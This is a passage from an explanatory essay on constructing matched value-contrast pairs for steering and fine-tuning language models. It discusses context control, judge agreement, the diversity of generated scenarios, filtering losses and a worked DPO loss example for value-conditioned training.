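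After this change, only 8 of the 25 most frequent words on each side were unique to it. "Family", "financial" and "policies" now appeared on both sides. The remaining unique words, such as "safe" and "secure" on one side and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other, had more to do with the value itself. Jin and colleagues report these counts only for the value of security.

Three people also checked 200 of the texts, ten pairs for each value, and found 98, 99 and 95 per cent suitable. However, they judged whether each text fitted the value or its opposite, not whether the two sides matched in other respects, so their ratings provide little evidence about how well the context was controlled.

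The classifier in step 4 takes an activation *e*, which is a list of numbers, and estimates the probability that it came from a supporting text:

P(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until P is close to 1 for supporting texts and close to 0 for opposing ones. The steering vector is *w* divided by its length, which is the direction in which P rises fastest. If "digital" helps separate the two sides, *w* will point partly towards "digital". While the model writes, ConVA adds just enough of the vector to raise P to a chosen threshold, and adds nothing if P has already reached it.

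When Jin and colleagues left out the context-controlled data, ConVA steered Llama-2-7b-chat less successfully across the ten values. This supports context control but doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because the controlled texts differ in two other ways that could also have helped. They are more varied, and they show people acting on a value, whereas the straightforward prompts asked only for sentences that promote the value or disagree with it.

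In a user study, three people read the same model's replies to 100 questions, such as whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious holiday or save it for her child's education. They judged how often the replies followed the intended value.

| Method | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConVA | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive activation addition (averages the differences between paired activations) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
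| A prompt saying that the model has a high level of the value | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The gaps are large, and the raters agreed closely with one another. The data cannot explain the gaps entirely, because ConVA also adjusts how strongly it steers the model during generation. The questions test only what the model advises, not how it acts.

ConVA did worse on power than on other values. Jin and colleagues suspect a limit in the models, since the other methods also did poorly on it, but the data may be part of the cause. When they converted the vectors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the words each one makes most likely, achievement gave "perseverance" and hedonism gave "indulge", but power gave "politician" among unrelated words such as "however" and "lifetime". (Security gave "diligence" but also "Installing", which may be left over from the word's digital sense.) On Qwen2.5-14B, removing a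 fifth of the pairs lowered the success rate for power and achievement by about 13 to 40 per cent and did not affect hedonism or stimulation. Jin and colleagues consider 100 pairs enough for all ten values, but power and achievement would probably benefit from more, given how much their success rates fell when 20 pairs were removed.

A developer with an unbalanced dataset can try to remove the topic from the vector afterwards. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a small test on ten concepts in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics. The steering score of one simple method fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Subtracting the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. A method that estimates the unwanted variation without topic labels reached 0.543. Removal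 works well for something as easy to identify as topic, but general good behaviour is harder to remove without losing part of the value.

### Length and answer labels

Length is hard to control because changing the length of a text usually changes something else. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the effects of length and style. The restyled training responses had a median length of 143 characters and the original ones 1,076, so either property could have caused the side effects of training. The researchers added a third set of responses, shortened to match the restyled ones. The model trained on this set behaved differently from the models trained on the other two, but shortening had also removed hedges, clarifying questions and lists, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of length.

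An honest reply that admits a mistake and explains it often needs more words than one that hides it. Making the two equal in length means padding the dishonest reply or cutting the explanation from the honest one, and a model can learn from either change. It may be better to let lengths vary within pairs and make sure that the side that supports the value is longer about half the time.

Answer labels can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On the contradiction items, correct outputs were almost always "contradiction" and incorrect ones "entailment". A vector computed from the difference between successes and failures would therefore capture a preference for a label rather than better reasoning. For the same reason, the options in a dilemma need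 to be shuffled before training.

### General good behaviour

Writing one side of a pair by rewriting the other keeps the topic the same, but it doesn't remove a difference that appears every time the value does. The ConVA vectors may contain such a difference. Security and self-direction imply different choices and lie in different regions of the Schwartz circle, yet their vectors pointed in similar directions. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language models understand values differently from people. But for all ten values, their prompts for the supporting texts include a suggestion to end with "a satisfying conclusion", and their rewriting prompt doesn't. Happy endings could therefore have added the same component to every vector.

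The problem is clearer in workplace data. In *PROTECT*, Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat (2025) used GPT-4 to turn an existing safety dataset into 15,000 training and 3,200 test scenarios. Each scenario has one response that complies with the relevant values and one that violates them. In one scenario, a manager likes an intern's idea for using customer data and considers going ahead without consulting the privacy team. The relevant values are privacy, compliance, integrity and innovation.

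The definitions of the dataset's 21 values overlap. GPT-4 wrote them, partly from the settings of a data-protection product, and ten of them mention security. Even the definition of calmness includes the phrase "crucial for managing security compliance". A model is therefore unlikely to represent these values as 21 separate things.

Mittal and colleagues used these scenarios for VIAS, which leaves one value out of the opposing prompt. In their first pairs, one side followed all the relevant values and the other broke them all. The vectors from those pairs were nearly identical, and they also had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.99 with a general direction from violating to complying. The range was 0.95 to 0.97 even for innovation, which one might expect to conflict with compliance.

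Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose activations had only three dimensions, for general good behaviour, honesty and innovation. Pairs whose two sides also differ in general good behaviour might give an honesty vector a = (3, 1, 0) and an innovation vector b = (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 9, and each has length √10, so the cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. Adding the honesty vector moves the model three times as far towards general good behaviour as towards honesty. Now suppose better pairs reduce the general good behaviour component of both vectors from 3 to 0.5. The dot product becomes 0.25, each length becomes √1.25, and the cosine falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Adding the honesty vector now moves the model twice as far towards honesty as towards general good behaviour.

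Leaving out one value at a time reduced the average overlap to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but only to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini. After filtering, Qwen had an average of only 18 pairs per value. Vectors computed from so few examples are noisy, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, noisy vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular to each other whatever they represent. Some of the drop in overlap may therefore be due to noise.

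The table gives fuller results for the combined vector on 800 test scenarios. Each figure is the percentage of scenarios in which the reply complied with every relevant value. The "values prompt" lists those values.

| Model | No steering, no values prompt | VIAS alone | Values prompt alone | Values prompt and vector from all-values pairs | Values prompt and VIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
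| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

Combining the prompt with vectors from the all-values pairs gave almost no improvement over the prompt alone, and in Phi it lowered the scores. VIAS improved on the prompt in every model, but the improvement was significant only in Phi. Its scores with the prompt are also the best from a range of steering strengths, which biases them upward. A second judge model gave much lower scores, 44 to 47 per cent for the unsteered models, but the same method did better under both judges in each of the main comparisons.

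VIAS's gains may come partly from making the model mention a value more often. Among the values that the prompt alone missed, VIAS most often recovered innovation. In the intern's case, Mistral with the values prompt sent the project to the privacy team. With VIAS added, it did the same but also stressed innovation within the privacy rules, which was enough to count as compliance. Only one side of each VIAS pair comes from a prompt that names the value, so the vector could easily encode a tendency to mention it.

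Less overlap did not lead to separate control of each value. To measure this, Mittal and colleagues divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the change in compliance with the other values. A ratio above 1 would have shown some independent control, but they got −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi.

### When the context is part of the value

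Close matching also has a drawback. A model learns only from what changes between the two sides, so it treats anything held fixed as irrelevant, even when it matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with a caption about two children eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from the caption, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. A model trained on many such edits can learn to check only the verb, and will then miss the error in "the three children are eating something".

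Joshi and He prove, for a simple linear model, that if the edits change only some of the relevant features, and those features carry less than about 77 per cent of the relevant signal, the edited data can produce a worse model than unedited data would. Their experiments with real sentences are consistent with this. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3 per cent on new examples of that kind, compared with 74.9 per cent for a model trained on ordinary data. But on edits that added or removed a "not", it scored 55.0 per cent, while the model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3 per cent. Training on more types of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

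For honesty, some pairs should contrast the honest reply with an outright lie, others with a half-truth or an omission. If every dishonest reply is an outright lie, the model may treat a misleading silence as acceptable.

The edits can also be larger than strictly necessary. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, so they generated looser rewrites that still resemble the original. Sentiment classifiers improved when trained on these rewrites, in some settings by more than when trained on minimal edits written by hand. A looser rewrite of the employee's dishonest reply could change the reasons it gives and the order of its points, as well as the one sentence that misleads the client.

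Whether an action upholds a value sometimes depends on the situation. Leaving the client's copy of a report uncorrected would be dishonest if the cost table is wrong, but fine if the only error is a misplaced comma. Pairs that hold the scene fixed and vary the action never show this. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar problem in a second task, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they trained BERT only on edits to the second sentence, it scored 67.0 per cent on new edits of that kind but 47.4 per cent on edits to the first. Training on both kinds, with twice as much data, gave 67.8 and 64.6 per cent. A value dataset could also include pairs in which the action stays the same and the scene changes.

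Deciding what to hold fixed can be hard, as the value of security shows. Most people would count a steady income as part of security, so the word "financial" in the original ConVA sentences was partly relevant. Once it appears equally on both sides, the pairs no longer teach that money is a common reason for security to be at stake. ConVA gets that information from a separate detector, which checks whether a question concerns the value and switches steering off if it does not. Without the detector, Llama-2-7b-chat's average score on four unrelated subjects from a general-knowledge test fell from 0.476 to 0.272. With it, the score was 0.455. Developers who fine-tune on matched pairs usually have no such detector, so they need other examples to teach the model when the value applies.

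## Filtering pairs and keeping the set varied

Suppose a developer has 1,000 valid, well-matched pairs about honesty, but 900 of them concern a mistake in a client report. A model trained on them may learn to admit mistakes in client reports and little else. A second developer has pairs set in hospitals, farms, courtrooms and football clubs, but in 200 of them the side labelled honest isn't honest. Filtering helps only the second developer, because it can remove invalid pairs but can't add missing scenarios. Coverage has to come mostly from how the developer prompts the generating model.

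### Checking a single pair

The examples below again use the employee who finds a wrong cost table in a report that a client already has. Each one fails a different check.

| Check | Requirement | A pair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct polarity | The supporting side upholds the value and the opposing side doesn't | Supporting honesty: "I send a new version and call it a formatting update." Opposing: "I leave the client's copy as it is." |
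| Realism | The situation could happen | The employee has 60 seconds to ring the client before the error bankrupts a country |
| Real conflict | In a dilemma, the two values recommend different actions | Honesty against loyalty, but the colleague who made the error wants the client told today |
| Comparable strength | Neither side is obviously the weaker piece of writing or reasoning | "I ring the client and go through the corrected figures" against "I delete the report and blame the intern" |
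| No leak | The wording doesn't name the value or hint at the label | "I honestly tell the client about the error" against "I leave the client's copy as it is" |
| No duplicates | The set doesn't already contain the situation | The same pair again, with an invoice for the report and a supplier for the client |

The meaning of "comparable strength" depends on the kind of pair. Both sides of a dilemma should be defensible. A lie to a client usually isn't defensible, but it can be as fluent, detailed and competent as the truth.

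It is easy to remove some of the wording that reveals a scenario's label, but hard to remove all of it. Rakshit and colleagues rewrote scenarios to exclude explicit mentions of values, which removes "honestly" but not "I come clean", a phrase that gives the label away just as clearly.

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, turned a similar list of checks into a filter. Their dataset, MFD-LLM, is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgements to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each dilemma has a scene and six actions, one for each concern, so any two actions could serve as a pair. With help from moral psychologists, the researchers wrote 14 rules for the generating model, GPT-4o. The rules require, among other things, that the actions be equally convincing, avoid words related to their concern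 and make sense on their own. The researchers then rephrased the rules as 20 questions and had GPT-4o score its own dilemmas. They selected 1,079 high-scoring dilemmas from more than 2,500, keeping the six concerns roughly in balance.

The published example suggests that the filter was lenient. In it, a manager at a software company discovers a security flaw that could expose users' data. Two of the options contain telltale words: the fairness option ends with "ensuring justice and accountability", and the loyalty option mentions "solidarity with the company". The sanctity option is to halt every other project and concentrate on "cleansing the software", which is much less convincing than warning the users. When nine models chose among all six actions across the dataset, they picked loyalty 3 to 6 per cent of the time. Jotautaitė and colleagues interpret the models' similar choices as a shared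 moral outlook, but weakly written loyalty options would produce the same result.

### How often judge models and people agree

One of the researchers also checked a tenth of the MFD-LLM dilemmas by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in over 92 per cent of cases. Raw agreement is hard to interpret when most items pass, because two careless markers would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

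κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each marker passed 90 per cent of items, the two would agree by chance 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. Observed agreement of 92 per cent would then give κ = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. *LAMUS* (2026), a corpus of legal arguments, gives 0.67 as the commonly accepted minimum for building text datasets.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on the ten Schwartz values with 1,000 short Russian texts. Two people independently chose which of the ten was the main value in each text. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison for moral foundations. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge model decided whether a chatbot's reply had broken a specific written rule.

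| Study | What they labelled | Model labels against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chetvergov and colleagues | The main Schwartz value in a text | κ = 0.76 (78.1% agreement) | κ = 0.58 (62.4%) |
| Rakshit and colleagues | The values a reply encourages or discourages | κ ≈ 0.62 | κ = 0.75 to 0.81 |
| *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* | The moral foundation an act involves | 86.5% | 92.1% |
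| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply breaks a given rule | κ = 0.71 (86.7%) | κ = 0.76 (88.9%) |

The first row makes the models look better than they are, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts that two models had labelled identically, then took the 100 highest-scoring ones for each value. Even on these fairly clear cases, two people chose the same value less than two-thirds of the time. Many texts express more than one value, so forcing people to choose one produces disagreement.

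Concrete questions seem to make judges agree more. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. But when Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, asked three frontier models whether replies complied with OpenAI's entire published specification for its models, the three models' agreement was only 0.42 (kappa). A filter should therefore use questions like "Does the employee tell the client that the figures were wrong?" instead of "Is this reply honest?", even though somebody then has to write a question for every scene.

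A judge model that agrees only moderately with the correct labels can still improve a dataset. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pairs are valid and the judge also passes 800. Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a kappa of 0.6 means that the judge is right about 872 pairs. It wrongly rejects 64 valid pairs and wrongly keeps 64 invalid ones. Filtering therefore reduces the share of invalid pairs from 20 to 8 per cent while losing relatively few valid pairs.

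Errors of that kind are systematic, which makes them more harmful than random errors would be. Across 20 models, Chetvergov and colleagues found that half of the wrong labels went to a neighbouring value on the Schwartz circle, about twice the chance rate. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of benevolence texts as universalism. A filter that requires the judge's first choice to match the intended value would therefore reject many good universalism pairs and accept some universalism texts as examples of benevolence. A more forgiving filter could accept a pair if the intended value is among the judge's top three choices. Counting the top three raised the models' success rate from 68 to 89 per cent.

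A judge can also give the correct label for the wrong reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that the best models matched the human majority's moral verdicts with a kappa of about 0.85 but gave different grounds for them. In the employee's case, a judge might approve the supporting side because ringing the client is polite.

### Testing a dilemma in conversation

Developers can also test comparable strength directly, by putting a dilemma to several models and seeing whether their choices split. The result depends on the form of the test, as Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. They built a pipeline called ConflictScope because existing alignment datasets contain few value conflicts. It works as follows:

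1. The developer supplies a set of values.
2. The pipeline samples two of them and generates scenarios in which an assistant faces a conflict between the two.
3. A language model plays the user and writes the message that opens the conversation.
4. The model under test replies in its own words. The pipeline evaluates these replies and derives a ranking of the whole set of values.

Liu, Ghate and colleagues compared these rankings with rankings from multiple-choice versions. In the open-ended tests, models moved away from protective values such as harmlessness and towards personal ones such as user autonomy. For example, a model might select "warn the user about the risk" from a list but help without a warning when a user asks. Putting a detailed ordering of values in the system prompt improved the match with a target ranking by 14 per cent.

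A dilemma that looks balanced in a multiple-choice test may therefore be lopsided in conversation. If the trained model will be a chatbot, the developer should run the check on written replies, although these take more compute to generate and need a judge to interpret them.

### Fixing variety in advance

A generating model left to choose its own topics tends to repeat them. *SimpleStrat*, which presents a method for spreading a model's answers across categories, gives the example of a model that plays rock 99 times out of 100 in rock-paper-scissors. Asking for randomness doesn't help much. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the problem, and one of the paper's test prompts includes the statement that the model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs.

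An ordinary program should make the random choices and put the results into the prompt, because it doesn't have this tendency. The value–action datasets do this with a grid of 12 countries and 11 topics, and *Right vs. Right* does it with a list of 23 domains. A grid guarantees different prompts, but the scenes can still be similar. For example, "health in Nigeria" and "health in India" may both produce a nurse with a long queue.

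For dilemmas, the program can also pick the values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) pairs values from opposite sides of the Schwartz circle. Its core set has 12 conflicts. Four of them pair power or achievement with universalism or benevolence, and the other eight come from the axis between openness to change and conservation.

Drawing pairs only from opposed regions of the circle leaves out 33 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten values. Some of the omitted pairs involve familiar conflicts. For example, a manager deciding whether to hire a struggling friend or the best applicant must weigh benevolence against universalism, which are neighbours on the circle. Opposed regions are a good place to start because their values are likely to conflict, but a set drawn only from them would never teach a model how to handle the manager's problem.

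### Why the generated scenes resemble each other

Even with a varied list of prompts, a developer usually needs several scenes from each one, and those scenes may be similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models repeat themselves by having each model answer 100 open-ended requests, taken from real use, 50 times each. It compared the answers using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so adding a second generating model may bring less variety than expected.

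The scores are high partly because the answers share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' reference figure of 0.1 to 0.2 came from answers to unrelated requests, and they describe it as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. A shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity, because their same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

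Counting ideas shows the repetition more clearly than similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent used a river. The next most common images were a sculptor, in 18.4 per cent of answers, and a pickpocket, in 16.4 per cent, while glaciers and candles each appeared in fewer than 3 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers used several images. A developer who requests 750 workplace scenes about honesty should expect a similar pattern, with one dominant plot and many less common ones. Without human answers to the same request, it is unclear whether people would be more varied, but training needs variety either way.

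Training on preferences is one likely cause of low variety in model outputs. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters favoured familiar text in 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings. The paper's analysis shows that, among equally good answers, training on such ratings raises each answer's original probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescales the results.

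Suppose a model originally sets an honesty scene in an office 50 per cent of the time, in a hospital 30 per cent and on a farm 20 per cent. With γ = 3, the values become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. After rescaling, the office gets 78 per cent of the scenes, the hospital 17 per cent and the farm 5 per cent.

Repeated characters and settings can also come directly from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. If scenarios with these repetitions are used to train the next model, it may repeat the same elements.

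### Asking for a spread of scenes

The usual remedy for sameness is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. Temperature acts on one word at a time, so the plot may stay the same while the phrasing changes. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) finds that sameness persists at high temperatures and attributes part of it to the fixed templates that chat models use to structure conversations.

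Verbalized sampling instead changes the request, so that the developer asks for five responses, each with an estimate of its probability, and can ask for only those with a probability below 0.10. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' tests on poems, stories and jokes, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one response at a time. In one family of models, diversity on poems under the ordinary request fell from 20.8 per cent after SFT to 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent for the model before either kind of training.

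Some of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once. People rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 when the model wrote them singly, 2.93 when it wrote five in a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. But for poems and stories, the plain list added little diversity, and asking for probabilities produced most of the gain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got their most varied answers by requesting them all in a single prompt.

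In the experiment most relevant to training, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions with each method, then fine-tuned three small models on the results.

| How the questions were requested | Average accuracy on three maths tests |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One at a time | 30.6% |
| Five in a list | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

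Training on repetitive data made the models slightly worse than using no data. The experiment didn't include scenarios about values, but there is little reason to expect repetition to be harmless there. For paired scenarios, it makes sense to ask for a varied set of scenes first and then write both sides of each, because the contexts no longer match if the model varies the two sides independently.

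Using several generating models can also help a little. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested 18 open models and scored their answers on quality and variety combined. On questions from real users, the best single model reached 23.8 per cent of the maximum score, and splitting the work between the best two raised this to 25.6. Choosing the best model for each question would have given 33.0 per cent, because different models did well on different questions. On a second, smaller set of questions, the best two models together did slightly worse than the best one alone.

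### Removing near-duplicates

Early filters compared words. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method by Yizhong Wang and colleagues in which a model writes its own training instructions, added a new instruction only if its overlap with every existing one was below 0.7. The measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Consider two scenes:

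- "A nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and must decide whether to tell the family."
- "A pharmacist hands a customer the wrong pills and must decide whether to tell the doctor."

Each scene has 16 words, and 11 of them match in order, so the overlap is 11/16, or 0.69. Both scenes pass the filter, although they are nearly the same for a model learning honesty. Comparing embeddings catches more rewordings like this, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it also rates different ideas as similar. A similarity cut-off of 0.8 would have marked a fifth to a third of their pairs of different ideas as duplicates.

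The two sides of a good pair are near-duplicates by design, so a developer checking for duplicates should compare each pair only with other pairs.

### The model-specification stress test

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues combined most of these methods on a large scale. They wanted to find contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's real conversations, and produced their scenarios in four steps:

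1. They sampled 150,000 random pairs of values.
2. A generating model wrote a user's question that forces a trade-off between the two values. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the questions, since each had its own style and favourite topics.
3. The model rewrote each question twice, so that the user leans strongly towards one value or the other.
4. The researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs, which left over 410,000 scenarios.

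The list of values allows about 5.5 million pairs. The sample covers less than 3 per cent of them, but each value still appears in about 90 pairs. Three versions of every question would make 450,000 questions, so roughly a tenth are missing. High-risk chemical and biological scenarios are under-represented because safety measures blocked them, so the refusals were not random.

Random pairs of values don't always conflict naturally, so some of the questions are forced. One question, written for "task adherence" and "business optimization", asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The value most obviously at stake is honesty, which is neither of the two. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post by researchers who reused the data, finds the questions reasonably good but the labels sometimes hard to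 interpret. The researchers also used a model to merge near-identical labels, which reduced 3,302 values to 2,940.

The dataset contains questions rather than pairs of answers, but its scoring scales would be useful for writing pairs. For each question and value, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways to answer, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme support (6), while holding the other value steady. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used these scales to score answers from twelve models. A developer could instead use descriptions 1 and 5 as instructions for writing the two answers in a pair, which would then differ by a known amount on one value, with some control over the other.

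To measure diversity, the researchers embedded all the questions and picked a subset. They began with a random question, then repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen, and stopped when the next addition would fall within a set distance of a chosen question. With that distance set to 0.4, the subset contained about 300,000 questions. They describe these as different enough to draw different behaviour from models, and estimate that at least 150,000 differ in topic or in the opinion the user expresses.

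The 300,000 figure is generous as a count of situations. For embeddings of length 1, a distance *d* corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2, so 0.4 means 0.92. In the paper's own example of two questions at that distance, both users have an offer from a start-up that would take 70 to 80 hours a week. Both have two young children, one of whom wants a football coach, and both had fathers who were always at work. (The paper also prints one pair of questions about crime statistics as its example for both 0.5 and 0.3, so at least one of those illustrations is wrong.)

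The number of value pairs also limits how varied the set can be. Every question comes from one of 150,000 pairs, and the rewrites mostly change the user's attitude, not the situation. A developer who trains on such data should therefore keep all three versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the test data will include situations the model was trained on.

### What strict filters remove

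Cases that fail a filter are often unusual. Before choosing their final 1,000 texts, Chetvergov and colleagues had two models label 43,165 candidates and kept the 14,516 on which the models agreed. They kept 58 per cent of the texts for power and 55 per cent for tradition, but only 20 per cent for self-direction and 19 per cent for stimulation. The remaining stimulation texts are presumably the obvious ones, such as those about parachuting or motorbikes. A text about someone who changes jobs every year out of restlessness could easily get two different labels and so be dropped.

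Close matching narrows the set in a similar way. A scene is usable only if one text can uphold the value and another can neglect it at about the same length, tone and competence. Telling a friend a painful truth may take an hour of conversation, while hiding it takes only silence, so situations like that tend to drop out, leaving those a person can settle in a sentence. Requiring both texts to respect other values as well removes still more pairs; in the VIAS study, at most 803 of about 2,965 candidates survived.

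A small grid shows how these losses combine. Take three countries, four topics and two scenes for each combination, which makes 24 scenes. With a pair for each of the ten Schwartz values in every scene, there are 240 pairs. Suppose six scenes are unrealistic or duplicate another scene. Removing them leaves 18 scenes and 180 pairs. Now apply Chetvergov and colleagues' survival rates to each value:

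| Value | Survival rate | Pairs left from 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 57.6% | 10.4 |
| Tradition | 55.1% | 9.9 |
| Security | 40.2% | 7.2 |
| Achievement | 35.6% | 6.4 |
| Hedonism | 32.4% | 5.8 |
| Benevolence | 28.4% | 5.1 |
| Conformity | 27.1% | 4.9 |
| Universalism | 23.1% | 4.2 |
| Self-direction | 20.0% | 3.6 |
| Stimulation | 19.2% | 3.5 |

About 61 of the 240 pairs remain. If pairs fail independently, nearly all 18 scenes keep at least one pair, so the developer could truthfully report 18 distinct situations. But the value of stimulation would appear in only three or four of them. Using the same number of pairs for every value would leave three each, or 30 in total.

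The real losses should be smaller, because these rates come from texts that were not written to express a particular value. The imbalance between values is likely to remain, though, so developers can plan for it. At a survival rate of 19 per cent, ten stimulation pairs require about 52 usable scenes, or roughly 70 before the checks on realism and duplicates. Ten power pairs need only about 23 usable scenes. It also helps to have a person read a sample of the rejected pairs for the values that lose the most, since the judge model will have rejected some valid ones.

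## Training a model to act on the value it is given

A developer can use a filtered set of pairs to train a value into a model permanently, so that the model is honest, for example, whatever its instructions contain. The developer can instead use the pairs to train the model to act on whichever value it is given at run time, so that its advice changes with the value.

Few people would want an assistant that becomes dishonest on request, so honesty is a natural candidate for a value the model always acts on. Training a model to act on whichever value it is given suits values that reasonable people rank differently, such as security and stimulation. These two goals need differently labelled data, and a dataset built to teach one fixed value often makes a model worse at following any other.

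### Why conditioning needs both directions

Consider two training examples based on the employee's dilemma, each made of a value, a scene and the reply that upholds the value:

1. Value: honesty. Scene: the colleague who made the error has asked for until Monday. Reply: tell the client now.
2. Value: loyalty. Scene: the same. Reply: wait until Monday.

Suppose the training set contains only the honesty example. A model can fit it by learning that "tell the client now" is the right answer to this scene, without relying on the word "honesty". Adding more scenes doesn't prevent this if each scene comes with only one value, because the scene alone still determines the reply. The trained model would give the same advice to somebody who asked it to put loyalty first.

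With the loyalty example added, the two inputs differ only in the name of the value, but they have different correct replies. A model that ignores the name has to assign the same probabilities in both cases, so it must use the name to do better than fifty-fifty. The developer needs no new text for the added example, since reversing the value reverses which of the two replies is correct.

### The DPO loss, with numbers

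The same argument can be checked in the arithmetic of DPO, which minimises this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log (π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)) ] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *c* the chosen reply and *r* the rejected one. A reply's probability is π under the model in training and π₀ under the frozen reference model. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how much a change in probability counts.

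Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that some training makes the chosen reply about seven times as likely as before (a log-ratio of +2) and the rejected reply about a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). With β = 0.1, the expression inside σ (the margin) is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474.

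The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although the chosen reply would then be less likely than before training. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the honest reply less likely, as long as the probability of the dishonest reply falls by a larger factor.

Suppose the model makes this change whichever value the prompt names. On the honesty example, the loss is 0.474. On the loyalty example, the labels are reversed, so the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974. The average is 0.724, worse than the untrained model's 0.693, and no change that ignores the value can bring the average below 0.693. A model that reverses its preference when the value changes has a loss of 0.474 on both examples.

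### Reversing the labels in practice

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, applied an early version of this idea to the reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, rather than to the model that writes them. They wanted the reward model to apply whatever principles appear in its prompt. They had a language model write two replies to each request and compare them under each of a list of principles. They then wrote a negative version of every principle. For each training example, they drew a few principles at random, negated some of them, and took the label from the principle that most clearly favored one reply, so the same reply could be preferred in one example and rejected in another.

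Choosing opposites was difficult here too. The positive version of the "Concise" principle requires a response that conveys the necessary information succinctly, while the negative version requires one that avoids answering the question. Avoiding the question is closer to the opposite of being helpful than of being concise.

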